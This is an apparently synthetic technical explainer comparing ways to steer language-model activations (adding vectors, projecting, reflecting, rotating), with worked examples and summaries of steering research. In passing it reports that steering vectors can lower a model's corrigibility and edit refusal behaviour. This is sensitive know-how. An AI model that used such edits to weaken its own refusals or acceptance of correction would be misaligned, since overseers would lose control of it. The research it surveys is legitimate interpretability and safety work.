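# Adding, projecting, reflecting and rotating: ways to edit a language model's activations compared

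## Four ways to edit an activation

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the vectors of numbers it computes as it processes text, without requiring retraining or a different prompt. Someone who wants less toxic output, for example, looks for a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with toxicity, then edits the vectors along that direction while the model generates text. The edit usually takes one of four forms: adding a fixed vector, projecting the concept out, reflecting the vector across a hyperplane (a mirror in many dimensions), or rotating it.

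### The vectors inside a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, and a stack of layers updates that vector in turn. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. In a transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, each layer has two sublayers: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately.

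Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. An activation, written h, is the content of that stream for one token at one layer: a few hundred numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a very large one. Leaving out the dependence on earlier tokens, a layer does this:

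h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h)), then h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the entire stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So no single entry of h has a fixed meaning, and if anything simple in h does carry meaning, it is a direction.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that directions carry meaning. An early hint came from word vectors, where "king" and "queen" differ by roughly the same vector as "man" and "woman". The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature has its own direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as days of the week that lie on a circle and numbers that lie on a spiral. The weak version, that some features have directions, is almost impossible to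 refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is meaningful only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. For example, in a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear probe (a linear classifier that reads a concept from activations) could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When researchers used "my piece" and "your piece" as the labels instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

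Steering assumes that the concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. Let s be a unit vector along that direction, which researchers usually estimate by comparing average activations with and without the concept. For an activation h, the dot product h·s, called the component along s, measures how far h points along the concept direction. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write an activation as a sum of many concept directions, each with its own coefficient, plus a remainder. Unless these directions are perpendicular to one another, h·s also includes contributions from other concepts, and an edit along s will change them too.

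One more piece of machinery matters, the Norm in the equations above. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm as a cheaper form of an older normalization step, and according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026) most contemporary language models now use it, including the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For an activation with d entries and length (norm) ‖h‖, it computes

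RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / (‖h‖/√d)

where g is a learned list of scale factors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Doubling h doubles the denominator as well, so the output does not change. Each sublayer therefore receives the direction of the activation without its length. The concepts seem to sit in the direction too. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes on seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes on activations scaled to equal length did about as well as probes on the raw ones, while probes that had only the norm to go on stayed near chance.

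An activation's length still matters because the sublayers add their updates to the unnormalized residual stream, so the same update turns a short activation further than a long one. Aparin and Gaintseva find that activation length affects how fluent the steered text is.

### The four formulas on two inputs

Two dimensions are enough to show the operations. The first axis represents the concept, with direction s = (1, 0), and the second represents everything else the activation encodes about the token. (The residual stream has no privileged axes, so we can always choose axes where the first lies along s.) The activations for two example inputs, h₁ = (3, 4) and h₂ = (1, 4), differ only in the concept, which is stronger in h₁. Their norms are 5 and √17, about 4.12.

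Additive steering adds the same vector to every activation:

h → h + αs

With α = −3, h₁ becomes (0, 4) and h₂ becomes (−2, 4). The shift exactly cancels h₁'s component along s, which was 3, but overshoots on h₂, whose component was only 1. The norm of h₁ falls from 5 to 4, while that of h₂ rises from 4.12 to 4.47. Choosing α is even harder in a real model. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that activation norms grow steeply with depth, so a shift that is large in an early layer can be slight in a late one.

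Projection, which many papers call directional ablation, measures the component along s and subtracts exactly that much:

h → h − (h·s)s

Both inputs become (0, 4). Reflection subtracts twice as much:

h → h − 2(h·s)s

This gives (−3, 4) and (−1, 4). The map is called a Householder reflection, and it preserves every vector's norm. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) uses it to edit activations, then adjusts the angle of the reflected vector in a second step. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) presents the formulas for addition, projection and reflection together, and describes projection as a way to erase a concept and reflection as a way to switch it to its opposite.

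Rotation needs a plane as well as a direction. Let b₁ and b₂ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane, usually with b₁ = s, and let x = h·b₁ and y = h·b₂. A rotation by the angle φ replaces the pair (x, y) with

(x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

and leaves the part of h outside the plane alone. At 90° the pair (x, y) becomes (−y, x), so the inputs become (−4, 3) and (−4, 1). Vu and Nguyen also describe a variant that turns each activation to a chosen target angle, whatever angle it started from.

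| Edit | h₁ | h₂ | Norms | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 4) | 5 and 4.12 | (2, 0) |
| Add −3s | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) | 4 and 4.47 | (2, 0) |
| Projection | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 4 and 4 | (0, 0) |
| Reflection | (−3, 4) | (−1, 4) | 5 and 4.12 | (−2, 0) |
| Rotation by 90° | (−4, 3) | (−4, 1) | 5 and 4.12 | (0, 2) |

The difference between the two inputs after the edit varies by row. Addition shifts both activations by the same amount, so a probe could still tell them apart with a new threshold. Projection makes them identical, so no later layer can recover which was which from these two vectors. If they had also differed on the second axis, that difference would have survived. Reflection keeps the size of the gap but reverses the order, so the input that had more of the concept now has less.

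After the rotation, both activations have a component of −4 along s, so a probe that reads only s gives the same reading for both. The difference between them is still 2, but it now lies along the second axis, together with whatever else the model represents there. The 4 that stood for unrelated content now lies along the concept axis, as −4. A rotation therefore loses no information, but it mixes the concept with the other axis of its plane, so its effect depends heavily on what is encoded along that axis.

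After projection, RMSNorm enlarges the unrelated content that remains, an effect the formulas do not show. With two dimensions and g set to ones, RMSNorm rescales every activation to length √2. The second coordinate of h₁ reaches the next sublayer as 1.13 without an edit and as 1.41 after projection, even though projection itself does not change that coordinate. After reflection, it is still 1.13. The effect is small when the concept makes up little of the activation. If the cosine between h and s is 0.1, projection shortens h by about 0.5%, and RMSNorm enlarges the rest by about the same.

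### One formula for projection and reflection

Projection and reflection differ only in how much they subtract, so one formula covers both:

h → h − β(h·s)s

The edit strength β is 1 for projection and 2 for reflection. The edit multiplies h·s, the component along s, by 1 − β and changes nothing perpendicular to s. At β = 0.5 the component halves, and h₁ becomes (1.5, 4). A negative β amplifies the concept. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) use values of β that range from partial suppression to amplification. They note that amplification cannot create a concept that is absent. If h·s is zero, the edit leaves h unchanged for every value of β, a limit that additive steering does not have.

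The norm follows from the same formula:

‖edited h‖² = ‖h‖² − β(2 − β)(h·s)²

If the activation has a nonzero component along the direction, the edit preserves its norm only at β = 0 and β = 2. The norm is smallest at β = 1, and it is larger than the original when β is below 0 or above 2.

Zhu and Zhu observe that directional ablation is itself an addition along the concept direction, with a coefficient that depends on the activation. In the notation here, a β edit is an addition with α = −β(h·s). It therefore changes each token's activation in proportion to how much of the concept is already there, whereas an additive edit adds the same amount to every token.

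Vu and Nguyen show that once norms are fixed, addition and projection also rotate h within the plane that contains h and s. Projection always leaves h at a right angle to s, so it turns h₁ by about 37° and h₂ by about 14°. Reflection doubles those angles, to 74° and 28°. A rotation by a fixed angle turns both inputs by the same angle within its plane.

### Running the edit

The usual way to apply any of these edits is with a hook, a function that the software calls each time a chosen part of the model finishes its computation. The hook takes the activation, applies the formula and returns the result, without changing the model's weights. Aparin and Gaintseva place a single hook three quarters of the way up the model, at layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and let it replace the activation at every token position during generation. Vu and Nguyen edit after each normalization step, so twice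 per layer. Zhu and Zhu instead edited only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes a single token. In tests on four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that continuous steering gives while preserving more of the model's general abilities.

A linear edit can also go into the weights for good. Before a sublayer adds its update to the stream, it multiplies some internal vector z by an output matrix W, so the update is Wz. Applying a β edit to the update gives Wz − βs(sᵀWz), where sᵀ is s written as a row, and this equals (W − βssᵀW)z. So one computes

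W′ = W − βssᵀW

once, stores W′ in place of W, and runs the model as usual. Glass and colleagues list the matrices that write to the stream, and so need the change: typically the token embedding, the attention output and the last matrix of the MLP. Gaintseva and colleagues stress the practical gain, which is that the edit then costs nothing at inference.

Glass and colleagues note that weight matrices cannot absorb the vector αs used in addition, because it is the same for every z. If a sublayer has a bias, a constant vector that it adds to its output, the bias could absorb αs. A rotation by a fixed angle in a fixed plane is a matrix, so it can be folded into the weights, as projection can. Rotation to a target angle cannot, because the angle of the turn depends on the activation. Gated edits cannot be folded in either, because they act only on activations that meet some condition.

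Editing activations with hooks can give a different result from folding the edit into the weights, most clearly with reflection. Suppose hooks reflect the residual stream after layers 10 and 11. The first changes a component of 3 along s to −3, and if layer 11 adds nothing along s, the second changes it back to 3. Folding avoids this because it reflects each update once, as the update enters the stream. Repeated projection doesn't have this problem, because a component that is already zero stays zero. With β = 0.5, each hook halves the component, so ten in a row would leave about a thousandth of it. A reported β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the edit is applied and how often.

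### What a user has to find out

The arithmetic determines what an edit does to one vector. Anyone using the edit on a working model also needs to know what it guarantees, what it damages, whether it is reversible, and whether its effect lasts.

Setting one coordinate to zero doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that projection removes all linear trace of a concept with the least possible change, but their proof assumes that activations have zero mean and identity covariance, meaning that they spread equally in every direction. Real activations may not meet these conditions. An edit can also do damage if the concept's direction overlaps with others, if the plane is badly chosen or if the edit changes the activation's norm. Adding 3s reverses the additive edit exactly, but projection can't be reversed from its result alone, because the projected vector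 (0, 4) could have come from h₁, h₂ or any other activation with a 4 in second place.

Whether an edit persists depends partly on the layers after it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's update, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighboring updates. They suggest this is one reason effective steering requires such large strengths.

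## Choosing the direction, the zero point and the layer

The formulas so far take the direction s as given and measure every activation from the origin. In practice, a user has to estimate s from examples, decide which value along s counts as neutral, and choose where in the model to edit. A mistake in any of these choices hurts some operations much more than others.

### Estimating the direction

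The two common ways to estimate the direction s both start from two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. The user runs the model on each text and records an activation at a chosen layer, often at the last token. The first method computes the difference in means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation with the concept and μ₀ the average without it, and divides δ by its length to get s. The second method trains a linear probe, which finds weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. The direction is then s = w/‖w‖.

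The two estimates can differ a good deal because a probe also accounts for how activations vary within each class. Suppose the class means differ by δ = (2, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights Σ⁻¹δ, which here are proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate alone carries no information about the concept, but subtracting some of it cancels noise in the first. The resulting direction is good for reading the concept but questionable for steering, because it lies 39° away from δ and moves activations by −0.8 along the unrelated second axis for each unit along the first.

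Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this effect in three models from different families. They built a series of directions (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something like a probe, and a large one gives the difference in means. For a fair comparison, they added each direction at the strength that shifted the model's next-token predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount. The best probes ranked an example with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference in means. The best steering directions lay closer to the difference in means than the best probes did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers 21–64% as far as the difference in means did. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference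 in means by 27–56%, but when the probe and steering texts matched, this gain vanished in two models and shrank in the third.

These results concern addition and, in a smaller test, rotation. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) reports a similar result for projection. Of the directions Dang and Ngo tried, the one that best separated the classes was the least effective to remove.

There are also theoretical reasons to use the difference in means. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider an ideal case in which every pair of examples differs by the same vector. The average difference recovers that vector exactly, while a classifier only approximates its direction. Nora Belrose made a more general argument in a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, addressing the possibility that the labels are wrong. If a user wants to edit truth,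 for example, the labels may reflect human misconceptions, or the model may rely on a related concept instead. Belrose assumes only that the model's own concept has a linear predictor η(h) = β·h + a, with β unknown, and that η predicts the user's labels better than any constant guess.

The assumption implies that β·δ > 0. If β·δ were zero or negative, η would be no higher on average for examples with the concept than for those without it. For the usual loss functions, which are convex and reward higher outputs on positive examples, a constant prediction would then have a loss at least as low as η's, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 can satisfy the assumption after suitable rescaling.

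Adding a small amount of a unit vector u changes η in proportion to β·u. If u has any part perpendicular to δ, some permitted β has a large enough component against that part that the edit lowers η instead of raising it. In the example above, β = (1, 2) is permitted, up to scale, and adding the probe's direction (1, −0.8) changes η by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Adding δ raises η for every permitted β, so the difference in means is the best choice in the worst case.

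The worst-case optimality guarantee covers the sign of the change in η but not its minimum size, since a permitted β can be arbitrarily small. It also assumes exact class means and a linear concept, and it applies to a predictor inside the model, which may not influence the text the model writes. The argument covers only additive edits, though a later EleutherAI post derives a similar result for erasing a concept.

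The method used to find the direction sometimes makes little difference. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues trained logistic regression probes for honesty and compassion, and the probe directions closely matched the difference in means at every layer. Vectors can also work in the same way without being similar. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha found that the difference in means and two kinds of trained vector had cosine similarities of only 0.10–0.42, yet acted through sets of connections that overlapped by about 90%. A low cosine similarity between two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong.

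An error in the estimated direction affects each operation differently. Suppose the estimate is off by an angle ε, and an activation has component c along the true direction and nothing else that overlaps with the estimate. Addition produces cos ε times the intended shift along the true direction, projection leaves a component of c sin²ε, and reflection turns c into −c cos 2ε. At 30°, addition keeps 87% of its effect, projection leaves a quarter of the component, and reflection produces −c/2 instead of −c. At 45°, reflection only reduces the component to zero.

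### The zero point

Suppose the class with the concept has a mean of 6 along s, and the class without it has a mean of 2. The aim is to make the first class look like the second.

| Edit | Mean with concept, 6 | Mean without concept, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add −4s | 2 | −2 |
| Project to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reflect about 0 | −6 | −2 |
| Reflect about 4 | 2 | 6 |

Adding −4s moves 6 to 2, as intended, and would do so wherever the origin was, because the shift needed depends only on the gap between the classes. It also moves activations that lacked the concept from 2 to −2. Projection to 0 puts activations outside both classes. Reflection about 0 is worse because it moves 6 to −6, where there are no data and no reason to expect later layers to behave sensibly. Reflection about the midpoint, 4, moves 6 to 2.

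Rotation also depends on the origin, because its angles are measured from there. If both means have a second coordinate of 8, the angle between them is 23°. Shifting all the activations by 100 along s keeps the gap between the classes at 4 but reduces the angle to about 0.2°.

The β formula from the previous section needs one extra number, the zero point m:

h → h − β(h·s − m)s

With β = 1 and m = 2, this is the projection to 2, and with β = 2 and m = 4, it is the reflection about the midpoint. Multiplying out shows that moving the zero point adds the constant vector βms, which makes the edit affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant.

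Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that the origin is a poor default. Typical activations lie far from it, and the normal level of most behaviors is not zero. Their method, affine concept editing, takes the mean without the concept as its reference point:

h → h − (h·s)s + (μ₀·s)s + αδ

The first three terms put every activation at the level of the class without the concept, and αδ then sets the level the user wants. In the example, α = 0 gives 2 for every input and α = 1 gives 6. In additive steering, by contrast, α is the size of a shift, and the result depends on where the activation started. (LEACE, an erasure method, uses the mean of all the data as its reference point instead.)

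Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models. The correction helped most clearly in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model that produced strings of digits and word fragments under plain projection but coherent text under the affine edit. The affine edit still gave imperfect control. The behavior still depended somewhat on the prompt, and the best values of α were slightly outside the range from 0 to 1.

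Later tests are less favorable to the affine edit. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five steering methods on three models, dividing each method's effect on its target behavior by its side effects on other behaviors. When the target was social bias, plain projection had ratios of 5.2, 5.6 and 6.9 on the three models, against 2.0, 4.2 and 2.2 for the affine edit. On hallucination, the affine edit had the higher ratio on two models and the lower on the third, and on refusal its ratio was higher wherever both methods had a result. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the zero point, because plain projection ran at the input of every layer and on every sublayer output, while the affine edit ran at a single layer.

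Dang and Ngo edit only after the last layer, in eight models, and vary how the projection is centered. Activations there cluster around a shared mean far from the origin. If that mean has a large component along s, activations from ordinary text do too, and plain projection changes them heavily. On Gemma-2-9B, half of the outputs collapsed into repetition.

One remedy is Marshall and colleagues' offset. Another, proposed by Dang and Ngo, is to remove the shared mean from the direction itself. They replace s with s − (s·m̂)m̂, rescaled to length 1, where m̂ is the unit vector along the mean activation for ordinary prompts. This cut the collapse rate on Gemma-2-9B to 1%. On the four models with the most overlap, the share of ordinary answers left largely intact was also 12 to 40 percentage points higher than with plain projection.

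On three of those four models, the offset changed 39 to 46 percentage points more of the ordinary answers than the centered direction did, so it was little or no better than plain projection. The offset cancels the average component along s, but activations also differ in how much of the shared mean they contain, and an edit along the original s still erases part of that variation. These results come only from the last layer. Marshall and colleagues edited near the middle, where later layers still process the result, so the offset may change a different share of ordinary answers there.

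### The layer, and what happens when edits repeat

Marshall and colleagues found that an edit at a badly chosen layer either did nothing or produced nonsense, and that the useful layers were near the middle of the model. Herbster and colleagues tested edits across the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found that edits for honesty worked best around layer 26 and edits for compassion around layer 29. Past layer 30, strong additive steering toward compassion severely damaged coherence. The best place does not carry over between models. Cheng and colleagues took their directions from a different layer and token position in each of three models. Siu and colleagues searched layers between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and discarded any setting that changed next-token predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed limit.

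A user can also edit many layers. Each layer gives its own estimate of s, and Vu and Nguyen choose the estimate that is most similar, on average, to those from the other layers, then use it in every layer they edit. Repeating an edit has very different effects depending on the operation. In the table, a component c passes through n edited layers, which write nothing new along s. The last three columns use c = 6, α = −4 and a 90° rotation in a plane whose second coordinate starts at 0.

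| Edit at every layer | After n layers | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add αs | c + nα | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection | (−1)ⁿc | −6 | 6 | −6 |
| Rotation by φ | c turned by nφ | 0 | −6 | 0 |

An additive strength tuned for one layer is too large when the edit runs at several. Reflection works only if the number of edited layers is odd. Fixed rotations add up, so rotating by 10° at each of 36 layers returns the activation to its original angle. Rotation to a target angle is as safe to repeat as projection, because it leaves an activation already at that angle unchanged.

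The main reason to repeat an edit across layers is that real layers write along s. Projection at every layer removes each new contribution. Repeated reflection treats contributions inconsistently because it reverses the last edited layer's contribution once but reverses the previous edited layer's contribution twice, leaving the earlier contribution unchanged.

A user can edit the residual stream directly or edit each sublayer's output before it is added to the stream. A single edit to the stream applies to everything that earlier layers wrote, and as Marshall and colleagues point out, nothing can bypass it, but later layers can still write the concept back. Editing every sublayer's output, along with the token embedding, prevents this. For a linear edit, this method gives the same result as folding the edit into the weights, so a reflection acts on each contribution only once.

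A 32-layer model adds 64 sublayer outputs to one embedding. Editing all 65 would add any constant in the edit to the residual stream 65 times, whether it is an additive vector or the constant that moves a zero point. Users who combine an affine edit with sublayer editing need to apply the constant only once.

### Checks before editing

The simplest check before generating any text is to compute h·s on stored activations from examples that were not used to estimate s, and see whether the two classes separate. *RAPTOR* (2026) includes an option to skip layers where the probe does poorly on held-out data. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes gradually reducing the edit strength at each layer to zero as the classifier's accuracy approaches chance. Poor separation is a good reason not to edit, but the check is less reliable for predicting that an edit will work, since Sadeghi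 and Becker's best probes were often poor steering directions. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a concept can also be present in nonlinear form, in which case a nonlinear classifier will find it but steering by difference in means fails.

The next check is the sign of each class mean along s. If one is positive and the other negative, the origin lies between the classes, and a reflection about zero will at least land on the correct side. Some methods, such as *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026), edit only layers that meet this condition. If both signs are the same, as with 6 and 2, projection and reflection need an explicit zero point. The cosine between s and the average activation on ordinary text is also worth computing. Ranking the eight models in *Centered Ablation* by this cosine gave almost the same order as ranking them by the number of ordinary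 answers that centering saved.

The last check, a random-direction control, does require running the edited model. A large enough push in any direction changes a model's output, so the concept direction must change it more than a random direction does. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, steering along the concept direction shifted the model's answer scores by 1.7 on average, while two random vectors of the same length shifted them by 0.78 and 0.64. A random vector could therefore produce nearly half of the raw effect.

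Sadeghi and Becker matched their random direction to the steering direction by side effect instead of length. Among questions that three models had answered wrongly with low confidence, steering toward "unknown" increased the share they declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for the random direction. When a model could sometimes produce the right answer, steering corrected 3–11% of its wrong answers and the random direction corrected 6–9%, so the corrections were not evidence that steering had helped the models retrieve knowledge.

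A random direction is too weak a control for projection and reflection. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between an activation and a random direction is typically about 0.016, so projecting out that direction leaves the activation almost unchanged. A fairer control is to move each activation in a random direction by the same distance as the real edit moves it.

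## Adding a steering vector

Additive steering has the simplest formula of the four edits, so most of the effort goes into building the vector and choosing where and how strongly to add it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced a widely used method, contrastive activation addition, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023).

### The procedure

The user first writes contrastive pairs of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behavior and the other its opposite. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer letter at the end, A or B, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they encode about the question. The activations also clearly encode the letter, so A should stand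 for the behavior in about half of the pairs to keep the difference between the letters out of the average.

The steering vector is the average difference over n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations at the answer letter in the two versions of question i. This is the difference in means, computed on matched examples.

To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted v at each layer in turn and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. They used the same multiplier at every layer even though activation norms grow with depth, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed the choice. During generation, they added v at every token position after the user's prompt.

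The last step is to try a range of values for the strength α. GPT-4 and human readers both rated the text worse at large multipliers, so Panickssery and colleagues kept to a limited range. In the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector was meant to raise the probability of the sycophantic answer, but on these questions it lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

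Values of α from different papers are rarely comparable. Some authors multiply a unit vector by α, some multiply the raw difference in means, and others express α in standard deviations.

### Two earlier methods

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes activation addition, which builds a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the prompts to the same number of tokens, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the activations at chosen positions in the user's prompt. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's outputs contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. In OPT, the method reduced a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency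 rose from 8.9 to 13.8. A vector from one pair also contains any other differences between the two prompts, so Panickssery and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise.

Inference-time intervention (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) edits the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each head's output to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes by ασ along each head's truthful direction, where α sets the strength of the shift and σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along the direction. With α = 15, the shift takes a typical head's output far outside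 its usual range.

Li and colleagues' shifts to attention head outputs doubled a score combining truthfulness and informativeness in Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In LLaMA-7B, the baseline score was 30.5%. Shifting along the direction between class means raised it to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe direction and 31.2% for a random direction. Each head's output passes through a fixed matrix before reaching the residual stream, so all the shifts in a layer add up to one constant vector, which Li and colleagues could store in the model's bias terms. Pham and Nguyen later used the method as a baseline for their pseudo-rotation.

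### When a shift is the smallest change

All three methods shift activations by the difference between two averages, or something close to it. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Representation Surgery* that this shift is optimal in one sense. They consider affine maps, h → Wh + b, that are applied only to activations from a source class, such as toxic text, and that give those activations the same mean as a target class, such as non-toxic text. Of these maps, the one that moves the source activations the least, measured by average squared distance, is a plain shift with W = I and b = μ₀ − μ₁, where μ₁ is the source mean and μ₀ is the target mean.

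A short argument shows why. Let D be the change that the edit makes to an activation. Then

E‖D‖² = ‖E[D]‖² + (total variance of D)

Matching the means requires E[D] = μ₀ − μ₁, so the first term is the same for every permitted edit. The second term is zero only if every source activation moves by the same vector. This holds whether or not the map is affine, so no nonlinear edit can do better.

The theorem only loosely matches ordinary practice. It fixes the size of the shift at the distance between the two means, whereas users try a range of values for α. It also shifts only the source class, so users must first identify which activations belong to that class. For gender, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this, with 96.8% accuracy. For toxicity, they edited an activation if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. Contrastive activation addition shifts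 both classes without classifying the activations.

Matching the means can still leave the two classes with different spreads. If the covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀ must match too, the smallest affine change is

W = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2), b = μ₀ − Wμ₁

In one dimension, W is the ratio of the standard deviations, σ₀/σ₁. Suppose the source class has mean 6 and standard deviation 1, and the target class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The plain shift sends an activation of 7, which is 1 above its class mean, to 3. The second map doubles its distance from the mean and sends it to 4. The average squared change is 16 for the plain shift and 17 for the second map. If the covariances are equal, W is the identity and the plain shift solves both problems.

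The stricter edit often had a larger effect. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's professions from their biographies and measured the gap in true positive rates between men and women. With Llama 2 7B activations, the gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 after the shift and 0.085 after matching covariances as well. With GPT-2 activations, the shift accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the gap from 0.168 to 0.094, and matching covariances lowered it further to 0.070. The shift also reduced the share of GPT-2 Large completions classified as toxic from 25% to 16%, but raised perplexity from 24.7 to 28.0. With the stricter edit, the toxic share was 9% and perplexity was 30.7.

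### Why a uniform shift erases nothing

When every input receives the same shift, the concept remains as easy to read as before. Let y be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and let p be the share of examples with y = 1. The covariance between activation and label is

Cov(h, y) = E[(h − E[h])(y − p)] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Adding αs to every h also adds αs to E[h], so h − E[h] and the covariance don't change. Singh and colleagues build on a theorem from earlier work on concept erasure: no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the two class means are equal. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the difference between the means, so a probe needs only a new threshold, as in the earlier two-input example.

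*Representation Surgery* equalizes the two classes' means by shifting only one class. If the classes are identified correctly, no linear predictor can then recover the concept from the edited activations.

A uniform shift is therefore unsuitable for a user who wants to keep later layers from using a concept such as gender. It biases the model toward one side of the concept, which can be an advantage. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text.

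The covariance result is exact for the activations immediately after the edit. But the next sublayer receives them after normalization, which shrinks the differences between inputs when the shared vector is large. In the earlier discussion of the zero point, a shift of 100 shrank the angle between two class means in the same way.

### What α does to the output

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that if a user adds αv at every position of a transformer's residual stream and lets α grow, the next-token probabilities approach those the model would compute from the normalized steering vector alone, regardless of the prompt.

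For smaller values of α, they analyze a simplified model that assigns one vector to each context, applies an output matrix and has learned its training data perfectly. For each possible next token z, let M(z) be its average log probability in contexts with the concept, minus its average log probability in the contexts used for contrast. In this model, steering reweights the original probabilities:

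p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) exp(αM(z))

Suppose three tokens have M = 2, 1 and 0.

| Strength | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| α = 1 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| α = 3 | 86% | 13% | 1% |

The middle token is related to the concept, and its probability first rises and then falls. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average, but that average rises with α. As α keeps growing, only the tokens with the highest M remain likely, which is one way that strong steering leads to repetitive text. The total probability of the target concept still increases throughout, along an S-shaped curve.

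Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, near α = 0, steering raises the model's cross-entropy (its average prediction error on its training data) in proportion to α². Steering in either direction increases the error, but halving a small α cuts the increase to about a quarter.

The simplified model assumes that each concept has its own separate set of tokens and that each context contains only one concept. Most of its predictions still held in eleven real models. Token probabilities rose and fell, and cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero and flat at large strengths. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely next token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest α before the output degenerates, then searching below it for the value with the strongest concept effect within a fixed limit on quality loss.

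More of the target behavior isn't always better, either. As Li and colleagues increased α, their combined score rose and then fell. Stronger steering made the model more truthful, partly because the model answered "I have no comment" more often.

### Why the same α acts unevenly

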